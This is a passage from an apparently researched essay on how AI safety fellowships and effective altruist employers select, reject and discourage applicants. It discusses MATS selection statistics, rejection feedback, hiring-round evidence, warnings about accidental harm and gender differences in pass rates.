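A scientist who is refused a grant usually still has a job, colleagues and a research topic, but someone rejected from a fellowship may have no connection to AI safety. Newcomers have also invested less in the field, and many could earn a good salary in software. These differences suggest that rejection would drive more people out of AI safety than out of science. However, the next Dutch grant comes years after the first and is harder to get, while a rejected MATS applicant can try again within months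 or go to one of a dozen other programs. The first stage of a MATS application now takes an hour or two, compared with weeks for a grant proposal.

The science studies also cover only people near the cut-off. If the 63 near misses on MATS's waiting list in summer 2026 reacted as the NIH scientists did, the decision would drive about eight of them away. This is a rough illustration, not an estimate, and it doesn't cover the other 2,014 people who got no offer. Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell how far their results apply beyond near misses.

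### Rejection letters and feedback

Organisations have begun to put more thought into their rejection letters. Almost all the letters in the 2026 collection, which came from more than twenty AI safety programs and employers, advise applying again. Nearly half recommend BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, and many suggest publishing work, for example on a blog. The person who collected the letters pointed out that being referred to BlueDot is frustrating for an applicant who has already taken all its courses. A few organisations sent only a couple of generic sentences.

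Some rejection letters are much more specific. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, described what successful applicants had done to stand out, and gave different advice to people at different stages. MARS, a part-time research program, followed up about a month later with more encouragement. MATS sent different letters depending on how far people had got, and one applicant who reached the last stage received long comments on their work test, many written by a language model. The Horizon Career Accelerator offered the most help. It invited its best rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington, gave them $400 towards application reviews, and put them on lists for employers. The same collection suggests a convention for people who were nearly accepted, though its author thinks this may be a bad idea.

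The advice to apply again suits some people better than others. The results of returning MATS applicants are encouraging, but these applicants chose to reapply and were probably stronger than those who didn't. Telling all 2,077 people without an offer that they would have a 15% chance if they reapplied would mislead most of them.

Detailed feedback is rarer than general advice because it takes a lot of staff time. A commenter on the letters noted that it can also create legal risks in some countries, for example if it reveals unlawful discrimination. Recruiters are also wary of giving feedback before people apply. In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, Richards said this had led to awkward relations with people who might apply to the recruiter's own organisation. Ambitious Impact's recruitment manager suggested that candidates rejected at a late stage ask for a 10- to 15-minute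 call, since employers worry less about what they say on a call than about what they write.

GiveWell now tells candidates early on that it will not comment on their performance, replies faster and writes in a warmer tone. Richards reported that only two or three of its reviews on Glassdoor, a site where applicants rate employers, had been negative in the past year and a half, or about 10%, compared with many more before. The reviews are few and come from people who chose to write one. They suggest that candidates were less annoyed, but don't show whether more of them applied again.

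### Work tests and shared lists

Many employers now pay for work tests, which makes a long search more affordable, but the tests still take up applicants' free time. In July 2025 a professional with 15 years' experience told recruiters that a seven-hour test, although paid, had made them much less keen to apply for a job they were excited about. Open Philanthropy's Evan Vandermeer replied that the risk of putting off strong candidates seemed acceptable because the tests were so informative. A colleague said Open Philanthropy was trying to use one test instead of two where it could.

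Shared lists are meant to help organisations recruit people whom others narrowly rejected. High Impact Professionals runs a directory of people looking for jobs, and some AI safety employers hire through a service, Impact Ops, that lets applicants agree to share their details. One applicant who agreed reported being invited to apply for other jobs. Some people are also building a shared database of rejected applicants, though it isn't public yet. This can happen informally too. Vandermeer mentioned that many organisations run closed rounds and invite only people they already know about, so a good application that fails may still lead to an invitation later if the applicant got far enough to be remembered.

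Any shared list can also spread a bad judgement. If one program wrongly marks someone as unsuitable and other programs can see it, that person loses several independent chances instead of one.

### Has anyone tested whether these measures work?

No AI safety or effective altruist organisation appears to have published a test of whether a tailored letter, a workshop, payment or a shared list makes rejected people more likely to continue. Open Philanthropy's recruiting lead, Phil Zealley, asked readers to get in touch if the hiring process had put them off, because such data are "extremely valuable and really hard to get".

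Outside the movement, Bapna, Benson and Funk (2021), in *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence*, randomly varied the reasons a staffing company gave rejected candidates. Women were less likely than men to apply again, but the gap almost disappeared when the message gave "fit" as the reason instead of quality, or gave no reason. In later slides, Bapna and colleagues advised employers to emphasise fit. They said this would not affect whether men reapplied, but that telling people other candidates were more qualified made them feel inadequate and made the employer seem rude. In 2018, effective altruist employers often told applicants that other candidates were more qualified, presumably to be kind.

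Bol and colleagues suggested that science funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came to the cut-off. This would cost almost nothing and might stop those who narrowly missed from assuming that they have no chance. Traag made the same suggestion in RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*, and also proposed temporary "bridge" funding for talented people who were unlucky. The Canadian health research agency already offers bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants it can't fund. Early winners had a smaller advantage there than elsewhere, and the grants may be one reason. Researchers have registered a trial, *Staying in the game*, to test whether telling rejected grant applicants their relative rank makes them more likely to apply again, and whether the effect depends on their gender, seniority or quality.

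A fellowship could run a similar trial. If 40% of near misses normally apply again, as in the Dutch data, and a better letter raises this to 50%, the program would need about 770 people, half receiving each letter, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS's waiting list of 63 is far too small. But 678 people reached its last stage in summer 2026 without getting an offer, so two rounds of that size would be enough, as long as somebody also recorded where the people who didn't reapply went.

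## Were the people turned away capable of the work?

A rejected applicant who gives up is a loss to AI safety only if they would have done useful work there, and organisations seldom find out whether they would have. In November 2025, a recruiter who has helped run several dozen hiring rounds for around 15 organisations wrote on the blog Good Structures that they had rarely seen an organisation check how its rejected candidates did later. A reader at an animal charity replied that they would like to check but did not have the time.

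The remaining evidence is indirect. If an organisation's tests and reviews poorly predict how people will perform, it must be turning away many who would have done well. Employers have also estimated how much worse their second choice was than their first.

### How well does selection predict performance at MATS?

MATS mentors rate their fellows on skill in the field, research ability, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The anonymous website about MATS selection combines these ratings into one score and compares it with what MATS knew about each fellow when they applied.

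The site uses three statistics. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same people match. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The share of variance explained is the percentage of the spread in mentors' ratings that the application data account for.

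| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (rank correlation) | Variance in ratings explained by application features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

The coding figures come from *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, which covers three cohorts that all took CodeSignal's standard programming test. Test scores predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Reviewers probably looked at the scores, which would explain why they predicted admission. The analysis also counted anyone caught cheating as scoring zero, which would raise the AUC for admission a little if those people were turned down for cheating.

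Each cohort's correlation with ratings is based on only 57 to 71 fellows, so it could be off by about 0.25 in either direction. The average across cohorts is about −0.09, give or take 0.14, so a strong positive link is very unlikely among the people MATS admitted.

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* adds education and reviewers' assessments of each applicant's background to the coding score. For the two later cohorts, it also uses central reviewers' scores for qualities such as publication record and motivation. The site's summary says these features explain "at most" about 25% of the variance, but the site also reports 34%. Both the 34% and the 26% are probably too high, because with about nine features and 55 people, as in cohort 9.0, even random numbers would explain around 17% on average. In *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, the site lists 37 and 58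 people for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, but the analysis itself has 57 and 67.

The site concludes that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". If so, MATS had little basis for choosing the last person it admitted over the first one it turned down.

### Only the people who got in have ratings

This conclusion goes further than the data support, because mentors rate only the people MATS admits. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. When a program admits only high scorers, their scores are similar, and the small differences between them can't predict much.

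Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and a program admits the top 5.7% by score. Among those admitted, the correlation would fall to about 0.2. Anyone who looked only at them would think the test nearly useless, although it had screened out weak applicants reasonably well.

MATS didn't admit people on the coding test alone, which can lower the correlation further. Suppose a program marks coding and research out of ten and admits everyone with a total of at least 14. Someone with 10 for coding and 4 for research gets in, and so does someone with 4 for coding and 10 for research. If both skills matter equally, these two will do equally well. The coding mark then predicts nothing among people who only just got in, even though it predicts a lot among all applicants.

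There is some sign of this at MATS, where fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for commitment to the mission in all three cohorts (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). People with weak coding scores may have needed to show unusual commitment to get in. The site recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, but the ratings can't show how the people the test helped to exclude would have done.

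The same thing happens with the automated application score that MATS introduced for summer 2026. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the score's AUC for predicting whom mentors would rank was 0.82 among all applicants to the empirical track, but 0.68 among those who reached the last stage. The higher figure is partly circular, because the score had already removed most of the low scorers before mentors could consider them.

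*A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, compared application data with later assessments of trainee doctors at five emergency medicine residency programs, and reported that selection factors did not correlate with performance as interns. These assessments also covered only people the programs had accepted.

Mentors' ratings are also hard to interpret. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the average rating stayed between 7.16 and 7.52 out of ten from cohort 6.0 to 9.0, although MATS added a central review in 9.0. It infers that the limit is the quality of the applicants, not how MATS chooses among them. But mentors may judge fellows against what they expect of a typical fellow, in which case the average would stay the same even if selection improved. Mentors also helped choose the people they rate, which could make them generous.

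### Applicants whom the score and the mentors judged differently

A few people reached MATS mentors in 2026 despite failing the automated screen. Their cases come closest to testing whether MATS wrongly rejected anyone.

*Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 14 applicants who had been rejected on their scores but were already training with one mentor, Neel Nanda. Mentors ranked eight of them (57%), compared with 19% of everyone at the last stage of the empirical track. Nanda runs his own selection process, so he may have ranked some or all of the eight himself. If so, the result would show that an experienced mentor wanted them despite their scores, but not that other mentors would have.

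Another 14 got through because their coding scores were in the top 10%, and mentors ranked five of them. The site compares them with the 14 lowest scorers who had passed in the normal way, and mentors ranked none of those. But the coding group's average application score was 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 average for the whole last stage, so it isn't clear why they needed a special route. The page also contains an obvious mistake, since it gives the cut-off as 0.00 but describes Nanda's trainees, who averaged 2.12, as clearly below it.

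Mentors ranked none of the other 892 empirical applicants rejected based on the score. This is almost no evidence about their ability, because only 11 of them were invited to a test or interview.

Among the applicants who reached the last stage, the score was an unreliable guide to the mentors' choices. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 of them into ten groups by score. Mentors ranked 38% of the top group, but they also ranked 19% of the lowest group and 30% of the third lowest. The page nevertheless says that people in the lowest groups were almost never ranked, and it recommends a minimum score at around the 30th to 40th percentile. By its own figures, a minimum at either percentile would have excluded 32 or 33 of the 130 people mentors ranked, about a quarter. Some of those people had probably entered through the special routes and had strengths that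 the score missed.

Megastream, a mentor group run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, also gave applicants a five-hour engineering test, which it had designed independently of MATS. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only +0.05 (95% interval −0.17 to +0.26) between the MATS score and the test results of the 87 people who finished. They had all passed several earlier screens, so range restriction applies here as well.

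Megastream rejected 80 of the 87 after the test. About 23 of those 80 were ranked by at least one mentor group, presumably a different one, so some people turned down by one set of assessors were wanted by another.

### How many good people would a reasonable process reject?

Nobody knows how well MATS's selection predicts performance among all applicants. The recruiter at Good Structures writes that even the best methods of assessing job candidates correlate only moderately with later performance, and that researchers disagree about how well some standard methods work.

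MATS made 126 offers in summer 2026. If applicants' scores and performance both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.5, it would have picked only about 32 of the 126 applicants who would have done best and rejected the other 94. Even with a correlation of 0.7, which is very high for a selection process, it would have rejected about 75 of them.

This makes it almost certain that MATS rejects some excellent people. It doesn't show that most of those it rejects are excellent, since 94 people would be less than 5% of the 2,077 who got no offer. Returning applicants' higher success rate also suggests that some of them were good enough, or nearly, the first time, though others may have improved between rounds.

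### Are second choices much worse than first choices?

Employers who spend months on a search usually believe that the best candidate is much better than the next. If they are right, they lose little by rejecting everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) used a simple simulation to work out when they would be right.

Whether the people turned away were capable of the work depends on how ability varies. If it follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, most people are near the average and nobody is ten times better than anybody else. As more people apply, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks to about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability is log-normal, more like income, a few people are far better than the rest, and the gap between the best two can widen as more people apply. An organisation with a thousand applicants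 might then be right that only one was outstanding.

80,000 Hours didn't know how performance is distributed in these jobs. It suspected the best people are far ahead in difficult creative work such as research, but it had also seen evidence that output is normally distributed even among doctors. The people who apply for a job may also be more alike in ability than the population they come from, because those who would be bad at it don't apply and those who are overqualified look for more senior jobs.

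The simulation offers less support for rejecting people when there are many places. In its log-normal version, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. One organisation that was trying to hire ten people at once told 80,000 Hours that it had lots of similarly good candidates and struggled to choose between them. A large fellowship is closer to hiring ten people than to hiring one director, although each MATS mentor group chooses only a few people.

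In 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of decision-makers from organisations that build the effective altruism community. They estimated how much money their organisation would need to be given to be as happy hiring its second choice as its first, and how much to be as happy leaving the job unfilled. A commenter on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* gave the medians.

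| | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| First choice rather than second (median) | $50,000 | $225,000 |
| First choice rather than second (mean) | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the job rather than leaving it empty (mean) | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few people gave very large figures. Answers typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents found these questions too difficult.

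Taken at face value, these answers imply that the second choice was still a good candidate. The gap between first and second was about a third of the value of filling the job at all, so the second choice would have provided roughly two-thirds of that value. Hiring both might still not have been worthwhile. Rethink Priorities calculated that the median value of a second choice for a junior job was $95,000, which might be about what a hire costs in salary and a manager's time.

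In the thread, Siobhan Ball dismissed the survey, saying it had only seven respondents, but seven was the size of a separate survey sent to other organisations. This one had 25 respondents, which is still a small group, and all of them answered while attending the same forum.

Another commenter doubted that the gap was so large, especially for junior jobs. If the second choice provides two-thirds of the value, an employer should be as happy with the first choice working about two-thirds of the hours for the same salary as with the second choice full-time, and the commenter thought few employers would accept that. Respondents also probably knew how their first choice had turned out but had never worked with the second. That makes it easy to overestimate the difference, particularly for people who want to believe they chose well.

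The commenter also objected that hiring is noisy, and used the SAT as a comparison. Even on that exam, the standard error of the difference between two scores was about 40 to 45 points on a scale from 200 to 800. An employer that ran the same hiring round five times and got three or four different winners would have little reason to think that any of them was far ahead of the rest.

The simulation of hiring rounds can be used to show how much noise matters. If ability is normally distributed, scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, and the top two candidates' scores are 0.3 standard deviations apart, the first choice has only about a 55% chance of performing better than the second. 80,000 Hours also added measurement error to its own model and found that this reduced the gaps.

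The person who first cited the survey noted in the same comment that its figures cover only the first and second choices after a thorough evaluation. An employer who skipped the evaluation might end up with its tenth choice or worse, and the loss could be much greater. Even with a slightly worse hire, an employer could lose more than 60 hours of staff time a year. This is a good argument for careful hiring, but it holds only if the evaluation can distinguish the first choice from the tenth.

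Ball argued that most communications and fundraising jobs don't need an exceptional person, so employers could hire more cheaply from a directory of candidates or from people they already know. A staff member at Animal Advocacy Careers answered that the wrong hire can cost three to five times as much as the hiring round. Ball calculated that hiring through contacts would still be cheaper unless it led to such a bad hire more than 15–20% of the time. Neither had data on how often that happens.

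### Hard-to-fill jobs and frustrated applicants

The same staff member's figures on readvertised jobs are the best available evidence that some employers struggle to find people. They cover about 3,000 adverts, of which about 380 were for high-impact jobs. Employers readvertised 18% of the high-impact jobs (roughly 68) and 2.5% of the others (roughly 66), so about an eighth of the jobs accounted for half of the repeat adverts.

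Part of the difference may come from how Animal Advocacy Careers defined the groups. It counted a job as high-impact if the employer received money from Open Philanthropy or the EA Animal Welfare Fund, and it also considered whether the job needed skills in short supply. Jobs that need scarce skills are harder to fill almost by definition. Some of the repeat adverts may also be due to the causes Michaels suggests, such as a low salary. The figures cover animal protection, and there don't seem to be similar ones for AI safety.

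Still, there can be a shortage of some skills and a surplus of others. When Rethink Priorities asked forum attendees which skills the movement would most need over the next five years, they rated leadership and strategy 6.8 out of 7 on average and philosophical training 3.0. In the thread, a commenter who hires researchers knew of tens or even hundreds of people they would be keen to hire in that role, but had much more trouble finding anyone who could develop and carry out a research strategy without supervision. Similarly, the recruiter at Good Structures found that searches for leaders and for recruiters consistently failed to produce strong candidates.

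An applicant in the first of these groups could be turned down for research jobs for years while hearing, correctly, that organisations can't find the people they need. Hiring that applicant would require more people able to manage them, and the money to pay both. The Animal Advocacy Careers staff member agreed with Ball that the animal movement had too few high-impact jobs for all its talented people. Her organisation had responded by also promoting donating and policy work.

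## Did warnings about accidental harm deter newcomers?

There is very little evidence that warnings about accidental harm deterred newcomers. People who heed a warning may never apply, so the evidence has to come from people who say that a warning stopped them. Far more people have complained about the opposite message, that the movement was short of talent and they should apply.

### What newcomers were told

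The main written warning is 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, which Wiblin and Lempel published in October 2018. 80,000 Hours steers people towards important, neglected problems, where a careless newcomer can do the most damage because setbacks matter more and the first few people in a field have a large influence on its reputation. In *New article* (2018), which announced the piece, 80,000 Hours called the topic "admittedly demotivating" and predicted that cautious people, who least need the advice, would be the most likely to take it to heart.

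80,000 Hours has since updated the article, which now discusses FTX. It covers six kinds of harm: mistakes through inexperience, damage to a field's reputation, drawing money and staff away from better projects, locking a field into poor early choices, putting off others who would have done the same work, and making coordination harder. For example, someone who has just learned that a new technology could be used as a weapon might publicise this to pressure politicians, and so alert the people most likely to misuse the technology.

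80,000 Hours considers global health relatively safe to enter. It considers AI policy and strategy perhaps the riskiest field it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is legitimate, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is coordinating groups with conflicting interests. Newcomers interested in AI policy therefore got the strongest warning.

None of these warnings are against applying for jobs. 80,000 Hours suggests that newcomers start at an established organisation that can supervise them, and generally work in a field for one to three years before leading a project or taking on higher-stakes work. Anyone who followed this advice literally would have sent more applications to established organisations, which were already rejecting nearly all applicants.

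The article also suggests that people who struggle to find training or build a network may do better to "stick to safer problems and methods" than to act alone in a delicate area. Someone with 20 rejections could easily read that as advice to leave AI policy. Selective hiring and the warning would then both discourage them, since they can't get supervised work and are cautioned against working alone.

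### The unilateralist's curse

Some of this advice rests on an argument in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When several well-meaning people can each carry out a project alone, the one who most overestimates its value decides for everyone. Harmful projects therefore go ahead too often, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.

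In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a project has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate of it is wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests.

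The unilateralist's curse does not apply to job applications, because applicants cannot appoint themselves. It applies to people who start projects, publish sensitive information or lobby politicians on their own. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which any one person can block a project, so the most pessimistic person decides and good projects fail too often. A founder who needs one large funder's approval is in a similar position. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

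80,000 Hours advises consulting informed people about a project and dropping it if a significant minority of them expect it to do significant harm. If they only think it won't achieve much, 80,000 Hours sees little reason to stop. A nervous newcomer who hears "I'm not excited about this" could easily mistake it for a warning of harm.

### Projects that funders declined

In 2023 a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund described nine anonymised cases, most of them rejected applications, in *select examples of adverse selection in longtermist*. Possible harm was at least part of the concern in three cases. They involved a project leader whose competence was in doubt in a sensitive field, an applicant with serious integrity problems, and an applicant with some "yellow flags" in their history. Most of the others involved work that was unoriginal or weak, or that had led to nothing the last time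 the fund paid for it.

The grantmaker chose the examples partly because they illustrated possible harms, and wrote that the main reason for rejection was that the expected results didn't justify the cost. Refusals over possible harm are therefore probably much rarer than one in three. Nobody outside the fund can count them, because the grantmaker usually thought it unwise or unethical to publish the reasons for a rejection. One concern was that negative information could discourage promising applicants.

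Caution was unnecessary in at least one of the nine cases. While the grantmaker was still looking into possible problems, another funder paid for the project, and a later check suggested that none of those problems had occurred. Without the second funder, the project might have gone unfunded unnecessarily.

ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives a similar example. Its team, then working under the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to fund Robert Miles's AI safety videos, when other funders were sceptical of public technical communication outside academic papers and dense blog posts. The videos have reached hundreds of thousands of people, and the team considers the grant one of its best. The other funders may only have doubted that videos would achieve much, not feared that they would do harm, and Miles got the money anyway.

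### Has anyone said that a warning stopped them?

No published first-person account seems to name a warning about harm as the reason its writer stayed out of AI safety. In one of the two that come close, *My mistakes on the path to impact*, a mathematics graduate blamed warnings about new projects for their loss of confidence in their own judgement, but kept applying for jobs.

The other account is *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue in which hath interviews Orpheus. In spring 2023 Orpheus was working at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and wanted to talk to congressional staff in Washington. Orpheus first consulted between 10 and 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most thought the idea was important and neglected but were unsure about it, several were in favour, and one fairly prominent person explicitly told Orpheus not to do it.

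Orpheus went ahead with the employer's approval and held 50 to 70 meetings. Staff were more open-minded than expected, and about four cared a lot about extinction risk and could help with legislation. Orpheus acknowledged that the meetings were hard to assess, since staff are supposed to be kind to visitors.

Of the 10 or more people Orpheus asked, one objected. That is probably not the "significant minority" in 80,000 Hours' rule, so Orpheus acted without going against the advice. Orpheus called the fear of politically inept newcomers "genuine and reasonable", but thought the wider culture was too protective and had "slowed down new policy efforts considerably". Most of the people Orpheus asked had never spoken to congressional staff. The culture may explain that, but they may also have lacked contacts or had different jobs.

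Two people blame warnings for something, but neither says a warning kept them out. Nobody appears to have measured the effect, and no published survey seems to have asked members whether advice about accidental harm had put them off a job or project. The closest result is that 10% of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey picked 80,000 Hours as something that had harmed their involvement, but their reasons may have had nothing to do with warnings.

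The lack of testimony is only weak evidence that warnings did no damage. Someone who quietly dropped an idea after reading an article may not remember why, and has less to write about than a rejected applicant, who can cite a date, a rejection letter and the hours spent applying.

### Complaints about encouragement

Seven of the published accounts and discussions blame one or both of the two messages.

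| Account | Blames talk of scarce talent | Blames warnings about harm |
|---|---|---|
| *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) | Yes | No |
| agent18 (2020) | Yes | No |
| *My mistakes on the path to impact* (2020) | Yes | Yes |
| *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism* | Yes | No |
| Orpheus and hath (2023) | No | Yes |
| *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (2025) | Yes | No |
| *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026) | Yes | No |

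Six writers blame encouragement and two blame warnings. The count is somewhat skewed towards encouragement, because most of the accounts are about job searches, and people who were told to hold back are less likely to have searched for a job.

The blogger agent18, who was choosing a career in February 2020, collected what people had been told about AI work. In a June 2017 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, "The world desperately needs AI strategists", the guest, Miles Brundage, said that AI strategy jobs were competitive and would probably remain so. That same year Carrick Flynn, who handled recruitment at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that the field's research questions were vague and very difficult, and that it had too little capacity to use new researchers. He asked most people interested in AI policy to wait. His advice may well have deterred people from AI safety, but it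 was about a lack of places, not a risk of harm.

Agent18 concluded from this and the 2019 post that working hard to qualify was pointless if there turned out to be no jobs. This is one of the clearest published cases of someone put off by expecting rejection.

80,000 Hours has qualified its message several times. Agent18 quotes a passage in which it conceded that its priority problems "aren't 'talent constrained' in general" and that its recommended careers needed a fairly narrow set of skills. It advised people without those skills to build them up or earn money to donate. Agent18 dates the passage to November 2019, though it may come from 80,000 Hours' article on talent gaps, published a year earlier. According to a commenter on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said in a 2020 podcast that generally talented people were no longer hard to find, but people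 with particular skills and experience were.

The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board told Siobhan Ball in 2025 that the problems the movement was trying to solve needed more talent, even if the movement itself had enough. That is consistent with the earlier corrections, but it is little help to rejected applicants. Ball warned that the whole movement could look less credible if applicants felt misled, and not just beaten by better candidates.

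### Should adverts tell unsure people not to apply?

Many employers in the movement tell people to apply even if they do not meet every criterion. *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, a forum post, recommends applying because an initial form often takes 30 to 120 minutes, about as long as people spend deciding whether to fill it in. Applicants also find it very hard to predict which offers they will get.

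Ball wanted employers to reconsider this advice. If she were hiring, she wrote, her advert might tell anyone unsure of their fit not to apply, since the inbox would fill up within hours. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that she wouldn't do this, because people are bad at judging their own fit and some groups are especially likely to rule themselves out. She also cared more about general strengths, such as judgement and organisation, than about skills specific to the role. Those strengths are hard to describe in an advert, so blunt wording might put off some of her favourite candidates.

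Ball answered that the wording was hyperbole, but said people who doubt their fit may be right and an employer shouldn't second-guess them. The staff member disagreed, saying some people are naturally under-confident in a way that has little to do with their skill.

Some evidence supports her view. *Hiring?*, a forum post for employers, reports that candidates with impostor syndrome often do not apply, including some who its author thinks would get the job. Muehlhauser provides better evidence, estimating that three of the five people Open Philanthropy hired in 2018 might not have applied without personal encouragement. An advert like Ball's might have deterred some of them.

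Another commenter on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* suggested a calculation for applicants. Suppose an offer is worth $20,000 to them, they have a 1% chance of getting it, and their time is worth $20 an hour. Applying is then worth $200 on average, and a one-hour first stage costs $20. All the stages together would take 40 hours and cost $800 (the commenter mistakenly wrote $400), but most people drop out early. If one applicant in ten gets past the first stage, the average cost is at most about $98, so applying makes sense.

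With 1,200 applicants for one job, an average applicant's chance is below 0.1%. That makes the application worth about $17, less than the cost of the first hour. So whether "just apply" is good advice depends on the job, and the applicant needs to know roughly how many others are applying. A commenter wanted employers to publish that number. Ball reported that she often got no reply when she asked for it. Publishing it would be fairer than either kind of wording, though under-confident people might still assume they were below average.

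Neither Ball nor the 80,000 Hours staff member cited an experiment, and no organisation in the movement appears to have published a comparison of two versions of an advert. A single employer would struggle to run a useful comparison. If an encouraging advert attracted ten strong candidates per round and a blunt one attracted seven, the employer would need about 15 rounds with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A job board that handles thousands of adverts could detect it much sooner, if employers reported how good the applicants were.

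The closest outside evidence is a randomised trial by Bapna and colleagues, in which the reason given in a rejection message affected how many women applied to a staffing company again. Small changes in wording can evidently alter who applies. But that message concerned a candidate's quality, and advert wording concerns the chance of success, so people who ignore either mostly risk their own time. People who ignore a warning about accidental harm may harm others. Such a warning might therefore affect altruistic people much more strongly, and a trial of adverts could not measure the difference.

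### When deterrence is the purpose

The best defence of the warnings is that they are meant to stop some people. If an inexperienced person gives up a plan to publicise a dangerous technology, the warning has worked, but application data and forum posts won't show the harm it prevented.

80,000 Hours says one of its biggest worries about the article is that it could accidentally discourage valuable projects. Whether the warning does more good than harm depends on how much damage bad projects do and who heeds it.

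A commenter on *select examples of adverse selection in longtermist* gave two sets of values for 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth about nothing. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each. The table shows the total value of the projects under different assumptions about whom a warning stops.

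| Effect of the warning | Harms are small | Harms are large |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | +600 | −1,000 |
| Stops half of all projects | +300 | −500 |
| Stops half of the good projects and a tenth of the bad | +140 | −1,700 |
| Stops a tenth of the good projects and half of the bad | +700 | +300 |

The commenter suspected that the first set was closer to the truth, because he thought the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and often look unpromising at first. He gave the example of Manifold, which got a grant after two other funders had turned it down. He offered the figures in reply to another commenter, who had pointed out that a bad project in this field can do far more harm than wasting the money spent on it, for instance if a funder pays for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing.

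A warning that stops people at random is useful only if the harms are large. If careful people run most of the good projects and are also the most likely to heed a warning, as 80,000 Hours predicted, the warning can make things worse whether the harms are large or small. A warning works better if it mainly stops careless people, but that is hard to achieve with an article anyone can read. Orpheus suggested that experienced people respond to newcomers with tips and specific examples of what could go wrong. This would take more of their time than writing an article, but it would give careful people less reason to give up and be harder for careless people to dismiss.

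## Who was affected most?

An organisation can lose a capable person before they apply, during selection or after a rejection. Application files cover selection well and reapplication partly, but they omit people who never applied, so there isn't good evidence on any group at every stage. The evidence is best for women, because pass rates by gender exist for four MATS cohorts and researchers have studied how women in other job markets react to rejection. One large survey of members covers ethnicity. A few figures cover credentials and career stage, mostly from single programs or hiring rounds. The evidence on country and visas consists of one figure from 2018 and a handful of first-person accounts, and the evidence on money consists only of impressions.

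### Women in MATS selection

*Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, another analysis on the anonymous website about MATS selection, reports how many men and women passed, which apparently means that mentors thought them good enough for a place. The figures for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 are approximate.

| Cohort | Men who passed | Women who passed | Women's share of applicants with known gender |
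|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 31 of 377 (8.2%) | 14 of 126 (11.1%) | 24% |
| 8.0 | 42 of 597 (7.0%) | 12 of 228 (5.3%) | 27% |
| 9.0 | 45 of 484 (9.3%) | 21 of 205 (10.2%) | 29% |
| 10.0 | 76 of 918 (8.3%) | 30 of 430 (7.0%) | 31% |
| All four | 194 of 2,376 (8.2%) | 77 of 989 (7.8%) | 29% |

Women passed more often than men in two cohorts and less often in the other two. In cohort 10.0, the 95% intervals overlap widely, at 6.7–10.2% for men and 4.9–9.8% for women. With all four cohorts combined, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2.4 percentage points in men's favour to 1.6 in women's, so women's pass rate might be up to a quarter lower or higher than men's. Only 70 non-binary people applied and seven passed, too few to compare.

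The table also covers only 1,373 of the 2,210 applicants in cohort 10.0, and gender is missing for the other 38%. In cohort 9.0 it is missing for 46%. The comparison could change if men and women with no recorded gender fared differently from those in the table.

MATS could be losing women even if men and women passed at equal rates, because the files contain only people who applied. Suppose that 700 men and 300 women are equally good on average, but half the women decide not to apply. If mentors hold everyone to the same standard and 8% pass, 56 men and 12 women get through. If all the women had applied, 24 would have passed, and the pass rates would still be equal. Equal rates can also hide unfair treatment, because if only the best-qualified women apply, a fair process should pass them more often than men.

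Executive recruitment shows the same pattern. Fernandez-Mateo and Fernandez (2015), in *Bending the Pipeline?*, studied 10,970 people considered by an executive search firm for top management jobs. The gender gap arose at the start of the process. Once the firm was considering a woman, she was no less likely than a man to get the job.

### Women who do not apply

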